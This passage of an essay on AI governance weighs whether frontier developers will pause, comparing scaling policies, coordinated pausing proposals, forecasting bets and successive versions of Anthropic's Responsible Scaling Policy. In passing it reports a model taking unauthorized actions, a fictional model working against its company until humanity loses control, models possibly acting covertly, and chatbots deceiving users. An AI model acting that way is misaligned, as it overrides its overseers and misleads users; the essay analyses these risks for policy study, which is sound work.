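The second step requires every serious rival to set a similar bar and test honestly. The bar must also be low enough that several companies can safely have models at that level. A model still exists after its developer stops scaling, so all of these companies have to protect their weights from theft, and everyone is only as protected as the least secure company.

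The third step needs a safeguard that research can achieve and that testers can distinguish from a convincing imitation. For models capable of taking over, Hubinger wanted developers to prove that they understood the model's inner workings. No test for this existed, and he proposed that policies leave an explicit gap for one because any measure defined too early would be easy to game. This was candid, but a company that couldn't proceed without passing the test would have billions at stake in how it was defined.

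Hubinger answered that governments should turn the voluntary policies into law before any model reached that stage. His plan therefore relies on companies' goodwill mainly at the beginning, when they would lose little by stopping. He pointed out that companies give up possible future value more readily than value they already have, which makes strict conditions easier to obtain early. The same tendency is a reason to discount promises that companies made when nobody expected to have to keep them soon.

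### Stopping at the same time

Under Hubinger's plan, the leader gives up its lead. In *Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett proposed a way for the leader to keep most of it. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses and the others learn of the result. They immediately pause work on similar models instead of continuing until they reach the same point. The first developer then investigates and adds precautions, and work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold.

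The pause would cover training and release, access to similar models already on the market, and the publication of related research. Stopping publication partly addresses the worry that followers would use the leader's ideas to overtake it. But Alaga and Schuett left open which models count as "similar". If a follower's weaker model doesn't count, the follower can continue until it catches up, which puts the leader back in the situation Hubinger described.

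They described four versions of the scheme:

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Money, prestige or national interest may matter more |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | A developer could pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | One outside auditor tests everyone's models | Developers may not trust one body with so much power |
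| Legal requirement | A regulator | Governments have to pass and enforce a law |

Alaga and Schuett preferred any of the other versions to voluntary pausing, which they considered a stopgap. They doubted that developers would sign a binding contract. They thought the mutual auditor was close to the best balance between what would help and what could realistically happen. They also saw a risk in using several auditors with different tests, since a company that was behind might want to trigger a pause so it could catch up.

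Antitrust law was their biggest practical worry, and the Sherman Act suit of September 2026 has made it much less theoretical. They thought separate contracts with a third party might avoid the problem, but they were not antitrust lawyers and did not claim to have settled it. Their paper also cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey is good evidence that experts supported this norm, though it gives very little reason to think a company would obey it.

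### Whether developers have to race

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, questions the assumption that a developer gains by racing at all. She starts from an ordinary arms race in which two players can each build or pass. Building costs 1. A player who builds alone takes 10 from the other, for a net gain of 9, and if both build, each loses 1. Building is therefore better whatever the other player does.

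She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of destroying everything, which costs each player 10 on top of any building costs. Calder's expected payoffs become:

| | Rival passes | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Calder passes | 0 | −10 |
| Calder builds | −1 | −6 |

Calder should now build only if it expects its rival to build. Both companies could race, or both could hold back, and in either case neither would regret its choice given what the other did. A credible assurance that the rival will hold back could therefore persuade Calder to do the same, whereas in the ordinary arms race it would not change Calder's decision.

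Whether a developer should build depends on the chance of disaster. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, a developer should build regardless of its rival if that chance is below 45%, and should never build if it is above 90%. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% for a civilisational catastrophe would put him well within the range where a developer should always build. But in these numbers extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction scores -100 instead of -10, and losing still scores -10, holding back becomes the better response to a rival who holds back once the chance of disaster passes about 8%. Two developers with the same estimate of the danger could therefore disagree about racing because one of them hates losing more.

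Grace stresses that she made up the payoffs, and she concludes only that it isn't obvious that AI developers are in an arms race. In one example from a more elaborate model, a player should put everything into safety even though its opponent is racing as fast as it can. Half of that safety work also protects the opponent's system, and this benefit outweighs the lost chance of winning. The example is most relevant to research that developers publish, because a precaution that one company takes privately with its own model won't make a rival's model safer.

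Grace also argues that people slow down valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning, apparently without any explicit agreement. In the early years of recombinant DNA research, the scientists themselves organised a moratorium and then drew up guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

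The cases in Grace's history are evidence against the idea that economic pressure always prevents restraint. They are weaker evidence that companies will choose to hold back, because the restraint came mostly from regulators, public disgust or professional norms. The DNA moratorium is the closest parallel, since the researchers stopped their own work, but they had no trillion-dollar valuation to protect.

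### Fixing problems as they appear

Rohin Shah expected developers to behave well for the more ordinary reason that nobody wants to build an AI that turns on its makers. In an interview he gave as a doctoral student at Berkeley, summarised in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he very roughly guessed a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from the people then most concerned about the long-term future. That figure leaves out other ways AI could cause a catastrophe, such as helping someone start a war.

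*Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) reports that Shah's confidence came largely from expecting AI to develop gradually and researchers to correct safety problems as they arose. He also thought that AI systems would become easier to interpret as they grew more powerful. Gradual development gives developers small failures to learn from before the large ones. They don't need to be unusually selfless to fix these failures, since a chatbot that deceives its users is a bad product and its maker will want to repair it.

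Christiano's warning about valuable products applies here. A company might train a model to stop telling the lies that testers catch, which would improve the product and raise sales but leave the model just as willing to tell other lies. Shah's forecast depends on developers recognising that such a patch doesn't fix the underlying problem, and paying for a real fix even when the patch would sell equally well.

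Shah later gave more weight to the people in charge. In 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, a podcast interview, he says that managers at the companies have to pick the right methods and know how to apply them in practice, even if humanity knows how to align AI with human intentions. He also takes some encouragement from how rarely planes crash. But airlines had decades of crashes to learn from, and outside investigators to make sure that they did.

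### Motives for restraint

Moderates base their forecast on several motives for restraint, and each would change a different part of the race model, which has variables for capability (c), safety level (s) and enmity (e).

| Motive | Why a developer might take more care | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | It loses public trust if people see it cutting corners. | Winning with a low s is worth less. |
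| Liability | Courts make it pay for the harm that it causes. | A disaster costs the winner more than the other teams. |
| Staff | Good engineers prefer a careful employer. | Higher s also raises c, so precautions slow the team less. |
| Customers | Some pay for reliability, and some stay with the runner-up. | Precautions cost less, and e falls. |
| Fear of accidents | Its leaders realise that a disaster is likely and would hurt them too. | The teams' estimate of the chance of disaster, 1 − s, rises. |

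Liability could greatly reduce the risk by giving companies a private motive for safety. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the model gives an 80% chance of disaster without liability. Suppose a company that causes a disaster must also pay a penalty equal to the whole prize. A follower that overtakes at safety level x then expects a payoff of x − (1 − x), which is positive only if x exceeds 0.5. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to 0.7 without tempting the follower to overtake, and the chance of disaster falls to 30%. With a penalty of four times the prize, it falls to zero.

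No court can make a company pay damages after everyone is dead, and a large accident could cost more than the company owns. Liability therefore encourages care mainly against accidents that the company would survive. Fear can grow with the size of the disaster, but only if the company's leaders believe the disaster could happen, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they do. Concern for reputation restrains a company only when outsiders can see what it is doing, so Alaga and Schuett suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, through which employees can report a developer that skips its tests.

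The staff and customer motives are probably the most dependable in ordinary times, because acting on them benefits developers every month. They also encourage the kinds of care that recruits and buyers notice. A filter that works well might attract both. A six-month halt in training could impress a recruit but lose a customer who needed the new model.

### Objections from other people worried about AI

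Much of the early criticism of scaling policies came from people who shared the moderates' fears. One reader of Hubinger's post predicted that safety advocates would secure rules that seemed to imply a pause, but that "when it really counts" the companies would interpret them differently and keep going. Another complained that Anthropic's policy and ARC's guidance both let a company break its commitments if it feared losing to a less careful competitor. That reader thought the exception was probably right given the circumstances, but wanted everyone to be much more open about it.

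Hubinger called reinterpretation a serious concern and said he was writing partly to attract public scrutiny. Christiano's reasoning partly supports him, since outsiders can compare a published rule with its replacement, which they can't do with a vague promise to be safe. But while publication makes a retreat visible, the company faces consequences only if staff, customers or lawmakers respond. Even Anthropic, the first company to adopt such a policy, rewrote its own in 2026.

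Partial adoption is a more basic problem for Hubinger's mechanism. When he wrote, only Anthropic had published such a policy, although he had heard encouraging signs from other companies. He argued that governments deal well with an industry in which 80% of companies have accepted a standard and the other 20% are charging ahead, because the solution is obvious. Christiano went further in the comments on his own post and assumed that the international community would use export controls against countries that refused to join. Both replies make sense as policy, but in making them Hubinger and Christiano concede that voluntary restraint cannot deal with a determined holdout.

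The critics also feared that the policies would displace regulation. Politicians who want to show that they have done something can easily endorse a company's scaling policy, especially one called "responsible". If political attention is scarce, a weak measure could use up the chance for a strong one. Christiano said he would have significant reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder. Karnofsky replied that where the public wants strict rules, politicians will treat the industry's own standard as a minimum, and where it doesn't, an industry standard that includes conditional pauses is much better than nothing. Hubinger thought that political influence grows with use, so early wins make later ones easier.

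The laws passed since then slightly favour the moderates, because they show that the voluntary frameworks did not prevent legislation. But Hubinger's mechanism needs a duty to stop at a fixed capability level, and a duty to publish a framework is far weaker. Nobody can tell whether lawmakers would have demanded more if the companies had offered less.

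## Where the two forecasts differ and how they were put to a test

Pessimists and moderates agree about most of what a frontier developer will do in an ordinary year. Both expect it to publish a safety framework, add inexpensive filters, and publicly express concern about the technology it sells. Both also expect some companies to do less than others. This behavior therefore doesn't show which forecast is right, although people on each side often cite it.

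Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all updated their frameworks in 2025. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* compares the three and finds that they share the same "bones": each company watches for stated levels of dangerous capability. It also notes that all three chief executives call reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A moderate might see this as the start of an industry standard, though a pessimist can point out that executives whose fears are only abstract would sign the same statement. Around the beginning of 2025, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek still had no published framework. This also fits both views, since pessimists expect the least careful company to set the pace, and Hubinger's plan allowed from the start for some companies charging ahead until governments stopped them.

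### Why a halt is better evidence than a framework

The two forecasts differ over restraint that requires sacrifice, and most clearly over whether a developer will stop while its rivals continue. A halt can therefore be much stronger evidence between them than a published framework. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pessimist gives a 95% chance that a developer will publish a framework and a moderate gives 99%. When the framework appears, a reader who was undecided between them should raise their confidence in the moderate's forecast only from 50% to 51%.

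When a developer has good reason to stop training for several months, the pessimist gives a 2% chance that it will, and the moderate 20%. After a single halt, the undecided reader should be 91% confident in the moderate forecast. If the developer carries on instead, the reader should still be 45% confident in it, because the moderate didn't expect a halt either. After five such occasions without a halt, that confidence would be about 27%. This last calculation assumes the occasions are independent, which overstates the evidence for the pessimist, since the same few executives make most of the decisions under much the same pressures.

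The two forecasts can be tested against the record only if people state their expectations beforehand, and few did. After Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Yudkowsky asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. In a discussion under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader who was willing to give him credit asked where he had said so in advance. Yudkowsky also asked people to count only final outcomes and ignore promises and arguable signs of hope. This is a sensible defence against press releases, but it sets no date for judging the outcome, so a sceptic can dismiss any halt as another arguable sign.

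### The wager between Habryka and Hubinger

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and Evan Hubinger did better. In October 2023, in the comments under a post by Karnofsky, they argued about whether Anthropic's new policy could ever force the company to pause. A critic had complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would stop. Hubinger replied that the critic couldn't have read it, because Anthropic had promised there, in bold type, to pause scaling "and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind.

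To catch a dangerous model in time, Anthropic planned to test its models at least once for every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms. It set the tests to trigger below the level of capability that worried it, aiming for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute.

Habryka thought the security rules were a checklist of expensive items that Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, however the model turned out. He couldn't imagine a case in which the company wanted to continue scaling but couldn't. He compared the rules to OpenAI's promise to spend a large share of its computing power on alignment research, which nobody would describe as a commitment to pause.

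Hubinger answered that the order mattered. The measures had to be in place before Anthropic had an ASL-3 model, so if the model came early, the company would have to wait. He conceded that this was a fairly weak condition, since people know in principle how to build such security, and that a lot depended on ASL-4 rules that Anthropic had not yet written. Still, he saw a reasonable chance that the security commitments would cause a pause, and he suggested a prediction market on it. Habryka opened one on Manifold, a site where people bet play money and the price serves as a probability. Habryka's Manifold question (2023) asked whether the security commitments in Anthropic's policy, as they stood on 28 October that year, would make the company stop scaling for a month or more. The terms were:

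- Yes requires Anthropic to have delayed scaling, or the development of more powerful systems, for at least one month as a result of those commitments.
- Habryka and Hubinger decide the answer together.
- If they disagree, Habryka asks Buck Shlegeris, Nate Soares, Holden Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, in that order, until one of them is willing to rule.
- The market resolves when Anthropic reaches ASL-4, or once neither man expects the answer to change, for example because Anthropic has closed or "RSPs aren't really a thing anymore".

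According to a comment written soon after Habryka's market opened, the price was 35%. It stood at 21% in February 2025 and 11% that October. The fall favours Habryka, but it is weak evidence. The market seems to have had only 29 traders on both dates. The terms set no deadline for a pause, but trading was due to close on 1 January 2026, so some traders may have been betting on whether a pause would happen by then. Hubinger had also warned that he didn't know whether Anthropic would announce an internal pause, and traders can't bet well on an event that may stay secret. Even so, the early price led one of the policy's critics to think that the security commitment might be more concrete than he had assumed.

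The market was still open in October 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its commitments four months later, which makes the market awkward to settle. A trader had asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped the commitments in the question. Habryka, who was himself betting on No, answered that new commitments would count towards Yes only if they were roughly the same as the old ones or stronger. If the changes were mixed, he would resolve it No, since the originals "did indeed not really matter". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports mixed changes. Anthropic still promises at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do, but some of its other commitments have become recommendations for the whole industry. On Habryka's terms that points to No, unless Anthropic had already paused for a month without telling anyone. Anthropic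 did announce training pauses in 2026, but they came after the rewrite and would be hard to trace to a security checklist from 2023.

The two men resumed the argument in February 2026. Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment, and he called the rewrite a broken promise. Hubinger replied that in 2023 he had only been defending the clarity of the text. He added that his case for such policies had always depended on governments turning them into law, which he now considered extremely unlikely. His 2023 essay supports his claim about law. His claim about the text is less convincing, because the critic had asked when Anthropic would "actually" pause, and the resulting market was about what the company would do.

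### When a safeguard is finished just in time

A conditional pause is hard to use as a test because a developer that finishes its safeguards early enough never has to stop. Defenders of Anthropic's policy counted this in its favour, since it rewards an early start. But an observer who sees no pause can't tell from that alone whether the rule worked perfectly or never mattered.

Suppose Calder promises not to train past a capability threshold until it has completed a security checklist. In June its model crosses the threshold, Calder declares the checklist complete, and training continues without delay. At least four different sequences of events could have led to this.

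| What happened inside Calder | What the rule did | Evidence it might leave |
|---|---|---|
| The security team was going to finish in April anyway. | Nothing | Plans older than the rule |
| Managers moved forty engineers from products to security, and so finished in June instead of September. | It worked, and Calder paid in lost product work. | Staff moves and late features |
| Calder removed the hardest item from the checklist in May. | It gave way. | An edited policy |
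| The model had probably crossed the threshold in March, but Calder called the tests inconclusive. | Calder avoided it. | A system card with strained reasoning |

All four histories would resolve Habryka's market as No. But moderates could fairly count the one with the forty engineers as a success for their forecast, and pessimists could do the same with the edited checklist and the strained reading of the tests. Neither side would learn much if the team was going to finish anyway.

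Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) contains parts of several of these histories. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy, so he knows the policy well but also has reason to defend it. He believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards) on certain weapons topics better than they would have without the policy. Much as in the story of the forty engineers, researchers prioritized the classifiers behind this resistance largely because the policy required it, and people in many departments had to cooperate to get them working.

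Karnofsky's account of security is less clear. Some staff thought the ASL-3 standard meant that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access shouldn't be able to steal the model's weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders. He suspects that Anthropic would have met this weaker requirement even without the main control it built, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic changed the security standard before activating its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and an outsider can't easily tell how strict the original was.

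Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the capabilities that would trigger the next tier, because reaching it would have required a pause or slowdown under the old policy. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Even if he is right, a rule with a severe consequence puts pressure on the people who set and apply the test that triggers it, and the pressure grows as the consequence gets closer. Habryka and Hubinger could have detected some of this with a second bet on whether Anthropic would leave the checklist and the threshold unchanged until it had met them.

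### Forecasts between the camps

Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus set firmer deadlines. *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked about pauses before 2025 prompted by dangerous capabilities. The answer was No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (Metaculus, 2024) asked whether any of the three would announce before 2026 a safety pause on all training runs above a certain size. A pause of any length would have counted, according to a copy of the question on Manifold, but forecasters put the probability at only 2.5% at one point in 2025 and 0.1% late in the year.

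These numbers were about dates, so they are a poor guide to whether developers would ever pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, although "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anyone who read the 2.5% as a general estimate of developers' willingness to stop would have been surprised within a year.

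Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made a more demanding prediction in January 2025. He argued that companies were unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrived soon. A safety case is a structured argument, which others can check, that a system is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Greenblatt doubted that even a company that sincerely wanted to make one could do so in a few years, and he didn't expect companies to stop until they could. He thought many Anthropic employees expected their company to be far more cautious than was plausible, but he also thought so much caution would be unwise while less careful rivals carried on. A published safety case that convinced independent reviewers would refute his prediction, but a six-week delay wouldn't.

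*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, makes detailed assumptions about how a leading developer would behave. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, at first withholds one of its most dangerous models from the public, but it uses the model internally to speed up research and does not hold back on training. Later its safety team finds evidence that a newer model is working against the company, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using the model. In one ending the committee continues with quick fixes and humanity loses control, and in the other it slows down and the company builds a safer system.

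The authors wrote the racing ending first and added the slowdown as a more hopeful branch. Their default is therefore pessimistic, but competition doesn't settle everything in it, because a handful of frightened people could have voted to slow down. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence of what developers do. It is useful because it specifies a pattern that either side can look for, in which a developer guards its releases while its own research speeds up.

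In 2026, Karnofsky is more hopeful than the pessimists about what safety frameworks can achieve, but he doesn't believe that any frontier company will unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of one. He says that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal of the policies he helped to design, and that some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. One of the best-known moderates therefore agrees with the pessimists about unilateral pauses. If all moderates predicted no more than this, almost nothing a developer did could contradict their forecast. The moderate forecast is worth testing only in its stronger form, which predicts that developers will give up something real without being forced to.

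### Four questions for the record

Developers' conduct can test that stronger form in four places.

| Question | What a pessimist should expect | What a moderate should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rules hold? | Developers loosen a rule when it is about to make them wait. | Developers keep some demanding rules through inconvenient cases, and change others for reasons that would persuade an outsider. |
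| Were promises kept? | They keep the cheap promises and drop those that cost computing power, time or control. | They keep some expensive promises too, and say so when they break one. |
| Did releases wait? | Delays are short, or happen to suit the business, and end when a rival releases something better. | Some finished models stay back for weeks or months although customers would pay for them. |
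| Did training stop? | It stops only after an accident or an order, and the most valuable work continues. | At least one developer stops or slows a major training run on its own judgement while rivals carry on. |

Rules and promises are useful evidence when compliance would have hurt the company. A company that kept nineteen easy promises and broke the only hard one would score 95%, but that score would be a poor guide to how it behaves under pressure. The reasons for changing a rule also matter, since a company can discover that the rule was badly designed. But it needs a much better explanation if it discovers this just before the rule would have stopped it from doing something than if it does so a year earlier.

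Releases are the easiest of the four to check, because outsiders can see when a product appears and who may use it. Training matters more to both forecasts but is much harder to observe. A developer might pause without announcing it, as Hubinger warned, or might announce a pause for weeks when it had no large run planned anyway. A halt in training is strong evidence only if outsiders know what the developer was about to train, what it kept doing during the halt, and what persuaded it to start again.

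## Whether written safety rules held when they became costly

Anthropic's safety framework is the most useful one to compare version by version, because the company made unusually strong promises in it and keeps a public log of changes. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and in the fifth it dropped its general promise to pause.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

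In version 1.0, Anthropic set out what it would do if a model tripped a test for the next safety level during training:

- If the stronger security was ready, switch it on and continue.
- If it wasn't ready, stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
- If the test had been too cautious, write a better one and update the policy before resuming.
- If the model really was close to the next level, stay stopped until the company had defined that level and built the security for it.
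- If the model had already passed that level, lock down the weights at once and decide whether to delete them.

The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy.

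Anthropic said in a footnote that it would judge a model's danger by comparison with a world that had search engines and textbooks but no language models from other companies. Counting those models, it reasoned, could start a race to the bottom. A rival's dangerous model would therefore not justify Anthropic having one. Anthropic might loosen its rules substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless scaling. It would do so only in consultation with governments and with as much public explanation as possible.

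### Changes made as the threshold approached

Anthropic revised the policy three times before it first had to apply the ASL-3 rules, on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

| Version | Time before ASL-3 took effect | Loosened or dropped | Tightened or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Seven months | Full tests every six months instead of three. No fixed sixfold safety margin. Early signs that a model could copy itself and survive alone no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically. | Anthropic has to argue that a model is far enough below each threshold. New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. |
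| 2.1, March 2025 | Seven weeks | No promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level. | New weapons threshold for models that help state programmes. Two AI research thresholds instead of one. |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Eight days | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop employees who can get access to the systems that hold the weights. | None listed |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The company had reasonable grounds for several of the looser rules. For example, it tested less often because the three-month cycle had pushed teams to keep running tests instead of improving them.

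One change in that version made the policy stricter. Under the 2023 rules, Anthropic treated a model as below the threshold unless a test indicated otherwise. From October 2024, it had to make the case that the model was safely below the threshold, and if it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed it. Soares had wanted developers to bear a similar burden of proof, but for the whole decision to keep scaling. Anthropic's rule is why it put ASL-3 safeguards on models whose biology results were ambiguous.

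Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, is harder to assess. In 2023 the company promised to define its ASL-4 tests before it trained an ASL-3 model, but it dropped that promise as the deadline approached. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, so it made more sense to review every threshold whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also partly kept the promise, because version 2.1 described more dangerous weapons and research capabilities that would need safeguards beyond ASL-3, though it left most of the details of ASL-4 for later.

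By 2025 the policy, then at version 2.1, also had a competitor clause. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. It would still have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the American government to act. In 2023 the company had reserved such loosening for emergencies like a rogue state being about to cause a catastrophe.

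The promise to pause remained through all of this. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would stop training until that security was in place. If the safeguards for an existing model weren't ready, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights.

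### The change to ASL-3 security

The May 2025 revision came closest to when the rules would apply. In March, Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In version 2.2, the May revision, Anthropic limited the requirement to "basic" insider risk, meaning people without access to the systems that process the weights. It classed anyone who had standing access or could request temporary access as a "sophisticated" insider and excluded them from the standard.

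The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition depends on access, not skill. At Calder, a recruiter who tried to copy the weights would be a basic insider. An engineer who maintained the servers would be a sophisticated one, even if she only plugged in a hard drive to copy the weights.

Anthropic argued that the weapons threat it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model. It said this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model. This is a reasonable argument about which danger is more likely, but one employee who posted the weights online could also give many people an unguarded model.

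Karnofsky says some staff thought the old standard covered technically skilled insiders and others did not, which makes the change look partly like a clarification. But the March wording favours the stricter reading. It excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders, which would have been odd if the standard had never covered ordinary engineers with access. Of the four histories of Calder's checklist, the change is closest to the one in which the company removes the hardest item just before the deadline. However, Anthropic published the change first and then put the rest of the standard into effect.

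### What version 3.0 replaced

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic instead published plans that it expected to carry out regardless of what its competitors did, along with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry that it said it could not commit to following alone.

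| What the model can do | Anthropic's rule in March 2025 | Anthropic's own plan from February 2026 | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic science training make biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that small groups won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make far worse weapons | Probably ASL-4 safeguards, not yet defined | ASL-3-strength protections covering more uses, and advice to policymakers | Protection that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to defeat |
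| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, to stop theft by states | Research into better security, records of all critical development work, and published risk assessments | Protection against states and malicious insiders, and a strong argument that the model has no dangerous goals |

Anthropic kept its safeguards for the capabilities in the first row, which it already had to plan for. It retreated in the other two rows, where it had not yet met the old requirements and doubted it could meet them alone. In its announcement, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND. The report considered the highest of its security levels for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

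According to the announcement, Anthropic also rejected the option of keeping the old structure and defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that they would be easy to satisfy. It decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy, and instead changed the policy openly before its models reached those levels. That was more honest, but the result is much the same for someone relying on the promise to pause.

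Anthropic added several requirements to publish information and explain its reasoning. It must issue a Risk Report every three to six months describing the dangers of its models, the protections in place, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports cover some models that the company uses only internally, including any that do large-scale research without human direction. These requirements make Anthropic more open than earlier versions of the policy did, since those focused on whether each model had crossed a threshold.

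The new rules also add a check on using competitors as an excuse. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are already dangerous and its own would add little risk, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can no longer approve that decision by themselves. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's ordinary management, must also approve the report. In 2025 the company only had to share such decisions with them.

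A Risk Report has no pass mark, however. The discussion in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) of models that might work against the company builds an argument from eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, though the report acknowledges in its limitations section that these abilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. Readers can learn more from this argument than from a completed checklist. But two readers could accept every fact in it and still disagree about whether the company should stop, and Anthropic makes the final decision.

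Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals, which the company describes as public targets and not hard commitments. Anthropic hopes that the embarrassment of missing one will make teams hurry, as the ASL-3 deadline did. One goal was to match or beat the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme at finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This shows that a target can get work done even without the threat of a pause, although Anthropic chose the target and judged the result.

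### The cases in which Anthropic still promises to wait

An appendix to version 3.0 deals with competitors. It concerns "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two cases:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
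- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor finds a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

These cases leave out the most likely one, in which a less careful company is close behind. The lead on Epoch's index changes hands every few weeks, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up. As in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a developer risks losing its lead through caution when a rival is close behind. Anthropic has therefore promised to wait when waiting is least likely to lose it the lead.

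The promise to match careful competitors could be more valuable, because it is one way to give a rival the assurance that matters in Grace's version of the arms race. But it depends on strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, so a single secretive company could keep it from ever applying.

### Later revisions to version 3

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the changes, some of which tightened the rules.

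In April the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that the appendix didn't cover. The company described this as mostly a clarification, but the statement is much weaker than the one from 2023, because a company can strongly consider a pause and then decide against it. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The Trust still can't veto changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting it.

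In May Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" well-supported teams create weapons far worse than COVID-19. The May version covers models that could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists such a team would need to create weapons at least comparable to COVID-19. This change lowered the required harm but seems to have raised the required ability. A model that saved an expert team six months of work without replacing the missing specialist could have met the February threshold but would not meet the new one.

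The threshold for automated AI research changed twice, in April and in July. By July, it would be met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In March 2025, a model that fully automated the work of one entry-level remote researcher would have required ASL-3 security and a written case that it was not pursuing dangerous goals. Anthropic now covers some of those risks separately, under misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but its threshold for automated research is clearly higher than it was in March 2025.

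The July revision clarified that doubling is measured against the past rate of AI progress, rather than against what people would achieve without AI tools. Suppose progress has been equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power every year. Doubling that rate would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold increase. If people working alone would achieve only a threefold increase next year, and AI tools doubled that rate, progress would be ninefold again. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because overall progress would be no faster than before.

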